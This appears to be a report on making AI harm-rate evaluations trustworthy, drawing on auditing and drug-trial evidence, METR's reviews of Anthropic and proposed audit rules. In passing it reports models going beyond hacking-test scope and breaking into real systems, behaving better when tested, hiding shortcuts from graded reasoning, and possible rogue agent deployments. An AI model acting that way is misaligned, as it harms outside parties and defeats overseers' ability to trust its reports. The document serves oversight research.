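*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a different system that the researchers tested with the regulator. Of 473 plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities, 233 chosen at random followed new rules for two years while the other 240 kept the old ones. Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Staff from independent engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings on unannounced visits,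 usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the more accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took new measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
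| Readings within the legal limit, according to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The auditors concealed about two thirds of the violations under the old rules and about one in seven under the new ones. The gap shrank by 81%.

Pollution varies from day to day, so some readings would have differed even if every auditor had been honest. But under the old rules, 73% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. If the plants had kept their emissions just below the limit, the colleges would have found the same cluster. The new rules reduced this false reporting but didn't end it, since 39% of the auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the colleges'.

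Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules, so better auditors joining the new system can't explain the improvement.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This matches how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. The size of the reduction is uncertain because a few plants under the old rules had extreme readings. Capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11. Similarly, an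 accurate harm rate might change a developer's behaviour only if customers or regulators act on it.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because random assignment, central payment, higher fixed fees and repeat measurements all began together and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any of them would have done much alone. Without repeat measurements, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers. If plants could choose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from being known as lenient.

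Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. But the researchers didn't assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the start of that year could have caused the jump. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the people checking the auditors might start to collude with them.

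The result applies best to harm labels that a second person can check against facts, such as whether an agent deleted a file, just as a second engineer can measure the same chimney. Two graders may disagree about what counts as harmful advice, so paying graders to match a checker's labels could teach them to predict the checker's opinions, including the mistaken ones.

The Gujarat auditors also collected their own samples, whereas an outside grader often has to rely on transcripts that the developer supplies. But the plants still had some control over the evidence. They knew the audit dates in advance and could run more cleanly on those days. Each year, between 26% and 36% of the plants in each group submitted no audit, and the researchers suspect that the dirtiest plants under the old rules were among them. A developer could similarly withhold its worst transcripts.

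An LLM judge earns no fee, but a developer can still seek out a lenient one, as the plants sought out lenient auditors. Random assignment prevented this in Gujarat, and letting someone else choose the judge likewise prevents the developer from doing it.

### Company-sponsored drug trials

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. A risk ratio above 1 means the finding was more common in the sponsored studies.

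| Finding | Risk ratio | 95% interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the independently funded studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 64% of the sponsored ones did. The figure for harms is the closest to an AI harm rate but also the least certain. It comes from only four papers, and its interval allows for a large bias in either direction.

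Standard checks of study quality didn't explain the difference. They cover whether a trial assigned patients properly, blinded the right people, followed patients to the end and reported its planned outcomes. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of these, and better on blinding. But the checks mostly cover how researchers conducted a trial. A company can also influence the result earlier, by choosing the question or a weak competitor, or later, by deciding whether to publish and how to word the conclusion. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several of these routes and quotes the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, calling the evidence of bias "definitive". That is too strong, since the review rates the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions.

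A quality check can miss, for example, that a drug was tested against a weak competitor. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, a review of 157 trials, found that industry-funded trials more often had positive results and more often compared the drug with a placebo or with nothing. However well a trial is run, a drug can usually beat a placebo more easily than it can beat another effective drug. Similarly, a developer could run a test flawlessly but use prompts that are unlikely to elicit harmful behavior.

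The best innocent explanation is that companies pay for trials of drugs they already have reason to think are good. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested this by looking at antidepressants and antipsychotics that had several trials with different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials comparing its drug Effexor with a competitor's drug, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

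Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own manufacturer sponsored the trial than when the same drug faced the same competitors without that sponsorship. Companies' tendency to test better drugs and choose weaker competitors can't explain this gap, because the drugs being compared were the same.

Most of the gap came from trials going unpublished, and the sponsor's advantage shrank considerably when Oostrom added them to the analysis. The advantage was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other rules and habits also changed around then. Differences in dose, trial length and patients didn't explain the gap, but sponsors may have made other choices that aren't in the data.

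This finding applies well to harm rates because it concerns selection, not grading. Every trial in the sample was double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors were supposed to know who was taking which drug, but blinding couldn't correct for the missing trials.

Publishing a plan may not be enough either. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 industry-funded trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 90% of the trials with a publicly available protocol and 84% of those without one, a difference that could be due to chance. But these were among the most cited trials, so they probably include unusually many successes.

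Sponsorship doesn't always inflate the measured effect. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reviewed animal experiments on cholesterol drugs and found larger benefits in the independent studies. The industry-sponsored studies still reached favourable conclusions more often (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28), but that difference could be due to chance.

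### Bias without dishonesty

The Gujarat auditors who reported pollution they hadn't measured must have known what they were doing. An assessor can also lean towards a client without realising it. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor.

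The difference is more striking because no real client or fee was at stake. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and they had recently left Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a criminal case. But the result is only moderately strong (p = 0.037), and when the auditors gave their own valuations, the groups did not differ statistically significantly.

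A second experiment tested whether people believe their own biased judgements. Volunteers acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a fictional company. Each agent gave a public valuation, then a private one to the researchers, who paid a $3 bonus if the private figure was close to the experts'. The private valuations still favoured the agent's side. Moore and colleagues conclude that the agents believed what they had said in public. This is plausible, although $3 is a small reward for changing one's mind. The agents had also just argued for a client, so they are more like an evaluator who helps a developer promote its model than a grader who only reads transcripts.

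Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this gradual, unnoticed process "moral seduction". *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman's testimony to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, argues that unconscious bias cannot be deterred and that disclosing the conflict is unlikely to help. The Gujarat experiment suggests this is too pessimistic, since the same audit firms reported much more honestly under different rules. But those rules added checks and also removed the client's power to hire and pay the auditor. The auditors were also measuring pollution rather than judging unclear cases.

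For human graders, the risk is greatest in borderline transcripts. Suppose 10% of transcripts are borderline, and graders hired by the developer pass 8 percentage points more of them than other graders would, the same gap as among the accountants. The measured harm rate would fall by 0.8 points, for example from 5% to 4.2%, without anyone lying. We can't tell from the accountants' results how large the effect would be for an LLM judge, but a judge can also become more lenient when its instructions mention what depends on the verdict.

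### Reputation and inside knowledge

Defenders of hired assessors argue that reputation keeps them honest, because clients have little reason to pay an auditor whose approval nobody trusts. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants acknowledges the pressure on auditors but maintains that they can be independent enough for readers to rely on them. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. Reputation should matter most in a market with a few large firms, because each has a lot of future business to lose.

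An assessor needs a good reputation with whoever hires it, and that client may prefer leniency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The credit-rating and auditing scandals in the US also suggest that having only a few large firms is not enough to prevent such problems without outside supervision.

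A grader's reputation also depends on someone discovering its mistakes. If only the developer and its chosen grader can see the transcripts, readers can't distinguish a careful grader from a lenient one. They could if an outsider regraded a random sample and published the results.

Developers know their own models best, and an outsider needs time to learn how a model works. This is another argument for letting developers choose their assessors, but a developer can share its knowledge with an assessor it didn't choose. Duflo and colleagues accept a version of the argument for financial auditors, who must learn a client's books, and suggest assigning them for longer than a year. The Gujarat plants submitted audits about as often under the new rules as under the old ones.

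Random assignment requires enough qualified assessors. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms working in the experiment's first year. If only two or three groups can test an advanced model, each can expect to assess the same developer again, so it will have a reason to stay on good terms with that developer even if someone else assigns the work and pays the fees.

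## Company-run safety evaluations and their outside reviews

Developers usually report their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, also publishes risk reports, in which it combines test results with other evidence to argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of these reports since 2025. Its reviews show in detail what an outside reviewer gets to see and how much of it the reviewer can publish.

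In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment (harmful goals or behaviour it didn't intend) that nobody has noticed. It gives four reasons: its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the way it trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. The first three offer some protection if the tests miss something, but Anthropic controls most of the evidence for all four.

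### What an outsider adds to a system card

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a short assessment by METR of how well the model can do AI research. METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a completed questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, with ten business days of access to the model and its written reasoning. METR drafted the text, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final version.

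METR could check whether the 212 scores were consistent with each other and with the trend from earlier models, but a few tests couldn't show whether Anthropic had measured them all properly. METR made clear in its own note on the assessment that it had not tested the model thoroughly, though a reader who saw its name in the card might assume that it had.

When an outsider runs the tests, the developer has much less control over the result. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the challenge in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI knew how many runs it had started, so Anthropic couldn't have left out these nine. AISI had deliberately left internet access on,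 and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking, so the result isn't a harm rate for ordinary use. With only 43 runs, the true rate under these test conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes hacking tests in which Claude was told that it had no internet access, although a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, its staff found another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. The search had missed this set, which contained a fourth break-in.

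There is no sign that anyone hid these transcripts. Anthropic apparently lacked a complete list of the runs with internet access, which a good transcript register would have provided. It found the gap before METR had graded any of the files, because an outsider was going to read them.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is encouraging, but a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, and Anthropic already knew what these four looked like. Rereading a random sample of the other 472 million transcripts wouldn't help much, because such incidents are so rare.

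### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR's access and Anthropic's power over the published text changed from one review to the next.

| Date and subject | What METR saw | What Anthropic could withhold or change | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, sample test data, answers from staff | Redacted its own report, and asked METR to comment on the cuts | Risk is low |
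| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five redacted passages, draft internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions | Redacted its own report | Risk is very low but not negligible |
| May 2026: automation of research by Opus 4.6 or weaker models | Additional non-public material | Left some evidence out of its report | Risk is very low, but the report doesn't establish this |
| October 2026: misalignment in models as of July | Internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact METR's review, but did neither | Risk is probably low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited |
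| November 2026: automation of research by models as of July | Private version of the report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information from METR's review | Risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes sending Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's verdict would depend. METR then asked how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors, what it had done about a "deceptive AI persona" in early versions of the model, and whether any employee had blown the whistle on the report. METR couldn't publish the completed checklist.

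METR could comment on the redactions, though. It found that the cuts were small, that Anthropic had marked each one, and that they protected against misuse or kept commercial secrets. It said the only cuts that mattered to its verdict removed details about the computing power behind Opus 4 and the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. Because METR had seen the unredacted text, these comments are much more useful to readers than unexplained redactions.

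An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor problems with Anthropic's report. The final version listed only 3 significant and 9 minor ones, partly because Anthropic had fixed some of the problems in response. A published review can therefore make the original work look better than it was. METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't have been robust against a developer trying to game the process.

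In March 2026, METR mainly doubted whether Anthropic's tests could detect misalignment in Opus 4.6. A model may behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR (2026) had read the five passages that Anthropic cut from the public report, and by the time it reviewed a revised version, it also had the internal review and the answers to its questions. But METR said it would have been less confident in its verdict if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. That kind of evidence isn't available for a harm verdict published at launch, or for one about a model that the company uses only internally.

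The May review was harsher. Anthropic had surveyed people about whether Opus 4.6 could automate research, and METR found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and question wording. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public reports that the model had automated a key field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* doesn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of its report.

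*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) drew on less evidence. The reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their October review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review but did neither. The reviewers made only minor changes after hearing its comments.

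The outside reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but they attributed this more to the models' limited abilities than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

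A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because reviewers may soften their criticism to get the review published. That doesn't seem to have happened much here, given how critical the review was. But the public would probably never have heard of a review that Anthropic had vetoed, so when the company has a veto, a published review is weaker evidence of what outsiders generally think.

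Anthropic also asked one of its own models to review the August report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The model took 24 minutes and began its review by noting that it had a conflict of interest. Such a review may catch factual mistakes, since the model can compare the draft with company files much faster than a person could. But it isn't independent evidence about misalignment, because a misaligned model might not report its own faults.

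METR agreed with Anthropic about the overall level of risk in all five reviews, though in May it rejected the company's evidence. In March and October it relied heavily on facts that might not hold for later models. A more capable model might still be safe, but METR could no longer say that it was too weak to do much damage.

### An assessment with most of the key evidence redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses research speed rather than harm, but it shows how little of the evidence behind an outside verdict may reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power,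 staffing and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what was slowing research down. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

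There was a good reason for the redactions, since publishing a method for faster AI research could itself be dangerous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

The public evidence alone leaves a lot of doubt. Anthropic's scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. But other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR's staff weren't unanimous, and said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. Readers who can't see the redacted evidence can't tell whether it should have moved METR towards the lower or the higher end.

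METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. The public version of Anthropic's August report said that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and described it as more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above two was plausible. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

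Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its private estimate but sounded more certain than the company was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. It also thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report would have had little basis for the second conclusion.

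Anthropic couldn't hide that it had redacted something, because METR had kept the right to disclose redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. But Anthropic could decline individual requests. Bot Mutiny reports that the company also stopped a planned check before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had intended to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

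### METR's report on four companies

METR had more control over the text of its report on an earlier project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their written reasoning, along with non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company then decided what non-public information METR could publish, but none had the right to approve the public report.

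METR looked at whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them hard to shut down. METR didn't need anyone's approval to publish this finding, which was less comfortable than a finding of low risk.

Any company could withdraw silently before approving the release of its information. If a fifth company had taken part, disliked its private report and withdrawn, readers would never have known. Withheld runs cause a similar selection failure, but here a whole company would be missing. A report covering only the companies that stayed could easily make the industry look safer than it is.

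METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that companies removed some interesting supporting details that it didn't flag. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. This is good editing if METR applied the same standard to flattering claims, but readers can't check whether it did. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which may have encouraged them to take part but made it harder to see which had the weakest safeguards.

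METR's later work with Anthropic gave readers clearer information about redactions. METR had more freedom over its conclusions in the multi-company report than in the October 2026 review, which Anthropic could have vetoed.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Such outsiders are called embedded evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and office space, and that Anthropic can still require some redactions. 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that their access is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

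Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. An embedded evaluator can read that material and tell the public what it means. For harm rates, the main advantage would be that evaluators could look for transcripts themselves instead of waiting for the company to choose some. They might find a folder of discarded runs, or notice that two teams count failures differently. But they would still need a complete register to be sure they had seen everything, and enough time to read a proper sample.

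Access also doesn't guarantee good tests. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes. A repeatable test lets a second group check the first group's results, which is difficult if only six people may see the evidence.

Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm, and is in early discussions with Hugging Face. Anthropic pays Accenture, whereas METR takes no fee, and Anthropic has said that how to fund such evaluations is still unsettled. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. One contract is unlikely to matter much to a firm of Accenture's size, but it could matter a lot to the team managing it. The Gujarat experiment suggests that the company under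 review shouldn't choose its assessors or pay them directly.

### How independent METR is

METR doesn't accept funding from AI companies or donations from employees of leading developers. Its supporters include charitable foundations, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. But it uses a significant amount of free computing credit from AI companies. It could probably replace those credits more easily than its access to unreleased models.

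That access is the best argument against METR's independence. METR can't do this kind of work without a developer's cooperation, though a developer can usually carry on without an outside review. METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this affected the design of the four-company project and which redactions it challenged. In November, it also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

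People also move between evaluators and developers. One member of the November team had received a job offer from Anthropic and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. These precautions are sensible, but the field is small, and many evaluators may expect to apply to a developer one day. A rule that requires evaluators to disclose job talks doesn't cover those who haven't started any.

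The best evidence in METR's favour is its published reviews. In May it wrote that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion, and the company still gave it much wider access from August. In October it called another report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment. An evaluator without close ties to the company would have been freer to criticise, but it couldn't have compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's estimate. Still, these reviews can't show how many criticisms METR softened or left out.

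Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, not just a verdict, so that trust in them matters less. Outsiders would still have to trust that METR wasn't lying, but they could judge its reasoning for themselves and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly to the companies. She adds that scientists outside the industry have different incentives from company employees, who stand to gain more from moving fast.

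Cotra's proposal would work well for a harm rate, because an evaluator could publish the number of runs, the rubric, the grading errors and a set of harmless transcripts without revealing how to build a weapon. She accepts that some redactions are necessary. The proposal is harder to apply when the most informative evidence is also a trade secret, as METR found six weeks later. For its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, METR published its methods but not its prompts or code. An evaluator also chooses which evidence to publish, so one friendly to the company could leave out the most damaging transcripts.

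### Evidence that training removes

Even an evaluator with every original transcript may be missing evidence, because a developer can accidentally train a model not to write it down. For example, a developer might intend to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, such as faking a test result, but mistakenly apply the penalty to the model's written reasoning too. The model could then learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts instead of taking fewer of them.

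The model might take 100 shortcuts both before and after such training, but mention 90 of them in its reasoning before and only 60 after. A grader who relies on the reasoning would then report that shortcuts fell by a third, although the model behaves no better. A second grader who relied on the same reasoning would agree, and comparing the transcripts with the original files would show no edits.

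According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". This makes it less reassuring when their reasoning shows nothing wrong, though it doesn't prove that the models learned to hide anything.

METR had asked Anthropic about this kind of pressure for its 2025 review. METR argued that a model might act on misaligned goals without stating them, especially if training had affected what it wrote. Graders can partly avoid this problem by relying on records of what an agent did instead of its explanation. When the harm depends on intent, as with a lie or deliberate underperformance, graders have fewer facts to check and need to know how the developer trained the model as well as what the transcript contains.

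## Requirements for independence and audit

Several standards and one US bill address who should assess an AI developer and what the assessor may see. They contain much less about how to grade individual transcripts or track test runs.

### What existing texts require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments that developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, defines independence strictly. Under its safety chapter, an "independent external" evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, and must be free from its control when reaching conclusions. A testing group that got most of its income from one developer would presumably not qualify. It is less clear whether a single fee would disqualify an evaluator, or whether a veto over publication would, since a veto controls what the public hears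 rather than what the evaluator concludes.

The code mentions blinding human graders, or reporting how often they agree, as examples of how to avoid biased labels. Reporting agreement is no substitute for blinding, because two graders who both know whose model they are grading can agree perfectly and share the same bias. Developers must also keep a detailed description of their evaluations for at least ten years after a model goes on the market, and show it to the EU's AI Office on request.

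The European Commission says the safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Even those companies may not need outside evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists one exemption for a model already shown to be comparably safe and another for a developer that can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second could apply often because so few groups are qualified.

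AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, sets "minimum operating conditions" (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*). One is that the evaluator has enough technical access to assess what it is testing. That condition alone doesn't settle who picks the grader, whether the evaluator gets a complete register, or whether anyone regrades the transcripts.

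Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make such wording more precise. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send prompts, read replies and see minimal information about the model. At the highest, they can also examine the model's internal calculations, retrain it and read comprehensive information about how the developer built and tested it. The highest level would help evaluators find dangerous abilities, but unless the information included a register, they still couldn't tell whether a published harm rate left out a tenth of the runs.

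Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels by how much an auditor must take on trust. Level 1 is the best current practice, where auditors still rely heavily on what the developer provides. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the developer. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so the researchers recommend Level 1 as a baseline and Level 2 as a near-term goal for leading developers. They also recommend that auditors define their own metrics instead of checking those a company has picked. Several of the researchers work for groups that audit or test AI models, which could gain from more demand for audits.

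*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the EU), comes closest to describing a transcript register. It advises evaluators to save complete logs of both the tested model and the LLM judge, to mark each run as debugging, development or final, and to record which settings they tried and discarded. It also advises them to compare the judge's labels with human ones on a representative sample. However, the guide mainly covers tests of ability. It excludes both tests of how a model tends to behave and attempts to break its safeguards, which produce most harm rates.

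The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside checks on large US developers. Companies with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety rules. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire a government-licensed assessor, who would report at least every six months on whether those rules are adequate. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

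| Text | Who chooses the grader or assessor | Records of runs | Second check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developer finds an independent evaluator | Detailed description of evaluations and results | Reproduction by outsiders, as one way to show that results are repeatable |
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Standard contract terms to stop developers shopping for a lenient auditor | Secure access to non-public information | Repeatable audit procedures where feasible |
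| International network's guide | Evaluator | Full logs, labelled runs and discarded settings | Human labels on a representative sample |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer hires a licensed assessor | Access to all records the assessor reasonably needs | Government can order a new assessment to validate findings |

A developer could follow the international network's advice on human labels by using its own staff as graders. The FRONTIER Act's audit provisions don't mention graders, harm labels or a list of runs, though the government could add them when it sets minimum requirements for assessments.

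### Requirements for harm labels

A developer should open its register before testing and number each run before it starts, so that deleting a run leaves a gap. Without such a register, even a well-meaning developer can lose track of runs, as Anthropic did when its search for break-ins missed a set of hacking tests. The register should include repeated runs and unreleased versions of the model, since a company can test many versions and publish only the best result, as has happened on Chatbot Arena.

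A developer could still run tests without registering them. An outsider can look for unregistered tests by comparing the register with records that the testing team doesn't control, such as the computing department's log of requests to the model. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) points out that a check for missing records needs an independent source that shows which records to expect.

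Before the first run, the developer should fix the number of runs, the rubric, the judge and the rules for excluding runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends approving a draft of the final report before anyone sets up the model. It warns evaluators not to adjust prompts or settings on the test items they use for the final result. The developer should settle the rubric's wording on separate transcripts too, since Zhang found that wording alone can change a harm rate.

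Someone other than the developer should choose the grader. In Gujarat, a reform that included randomly assigning auditors removed most of the false reporting. An LLM judge also shouldn't come from the tested model's family, given the leniency that *CAREBench* found. A judge from a rival company may have blind spots of its own, so it would be safer to draw two judges from different companies at random from an approved list. The developer should learn which judges were chosen only after handing over the transcripts. Otherwise it could train its model to write in a style those judges tend to pass.

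Graders should receive masked transcripts, without the names of the model and company or any mention of what depends on the verdict. The developer shouldn't do the masking, because it could also remove evidence. GSK did the masking for the first round of the RECORD re-evaluation. If only the developer can do the masking, an auditor should compare some of the masked transcripts with the originals. The judge should still come from another model family, since Ansari and colleagues found self-preference even without names.

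The evaluator should publish the judge's error rates along with the harm rate. It should measure those error rates on the tested model's own transcripts, because a judge's accuracy can vary between models, as it did for Fiedler's exam judges. The evaluator should also state the conditions under which the figures hold, and the figures should lapse when those conditions change, for example when a developer updates its model. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same for audit findings.

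Finally, the outsider needs the right to publish its disagreement and to disclose what the developer removed. METR had the right to disclose redactions in some of its reviews of Anthropic, but Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the misalignment section in the company's August 2026 risk report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a licensed assessor would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't suppress it. The developer would publish a redacted version and have to explain the redactions. If officials thought a redaction was excessive, the government would have 30 days to review it.

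### A worked audit

Suppose a developer's register lists 20,000 runs. The developer's judge labelled 200 transcripts harmful and 19,800 safe, a harm rate of 1%. An outsider reads in full the 200 transcripts labelled harmful and agrees with every label. The outsider then reads a random sample of 300 transcripts labelled safe and finds that 3 are harmful.

Three in 300 is 1%, so the judge probably missed about 198 harmful transcripts among the 19,800. The corrected harm rate is

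(200 + 19,800 × 3/300) / 20,000 = 398/20,000 ≈ 2.0%

The true rate is probably about twice the published rate, even though the judge was right about every transcript it flagged and about 99% of those it passed.

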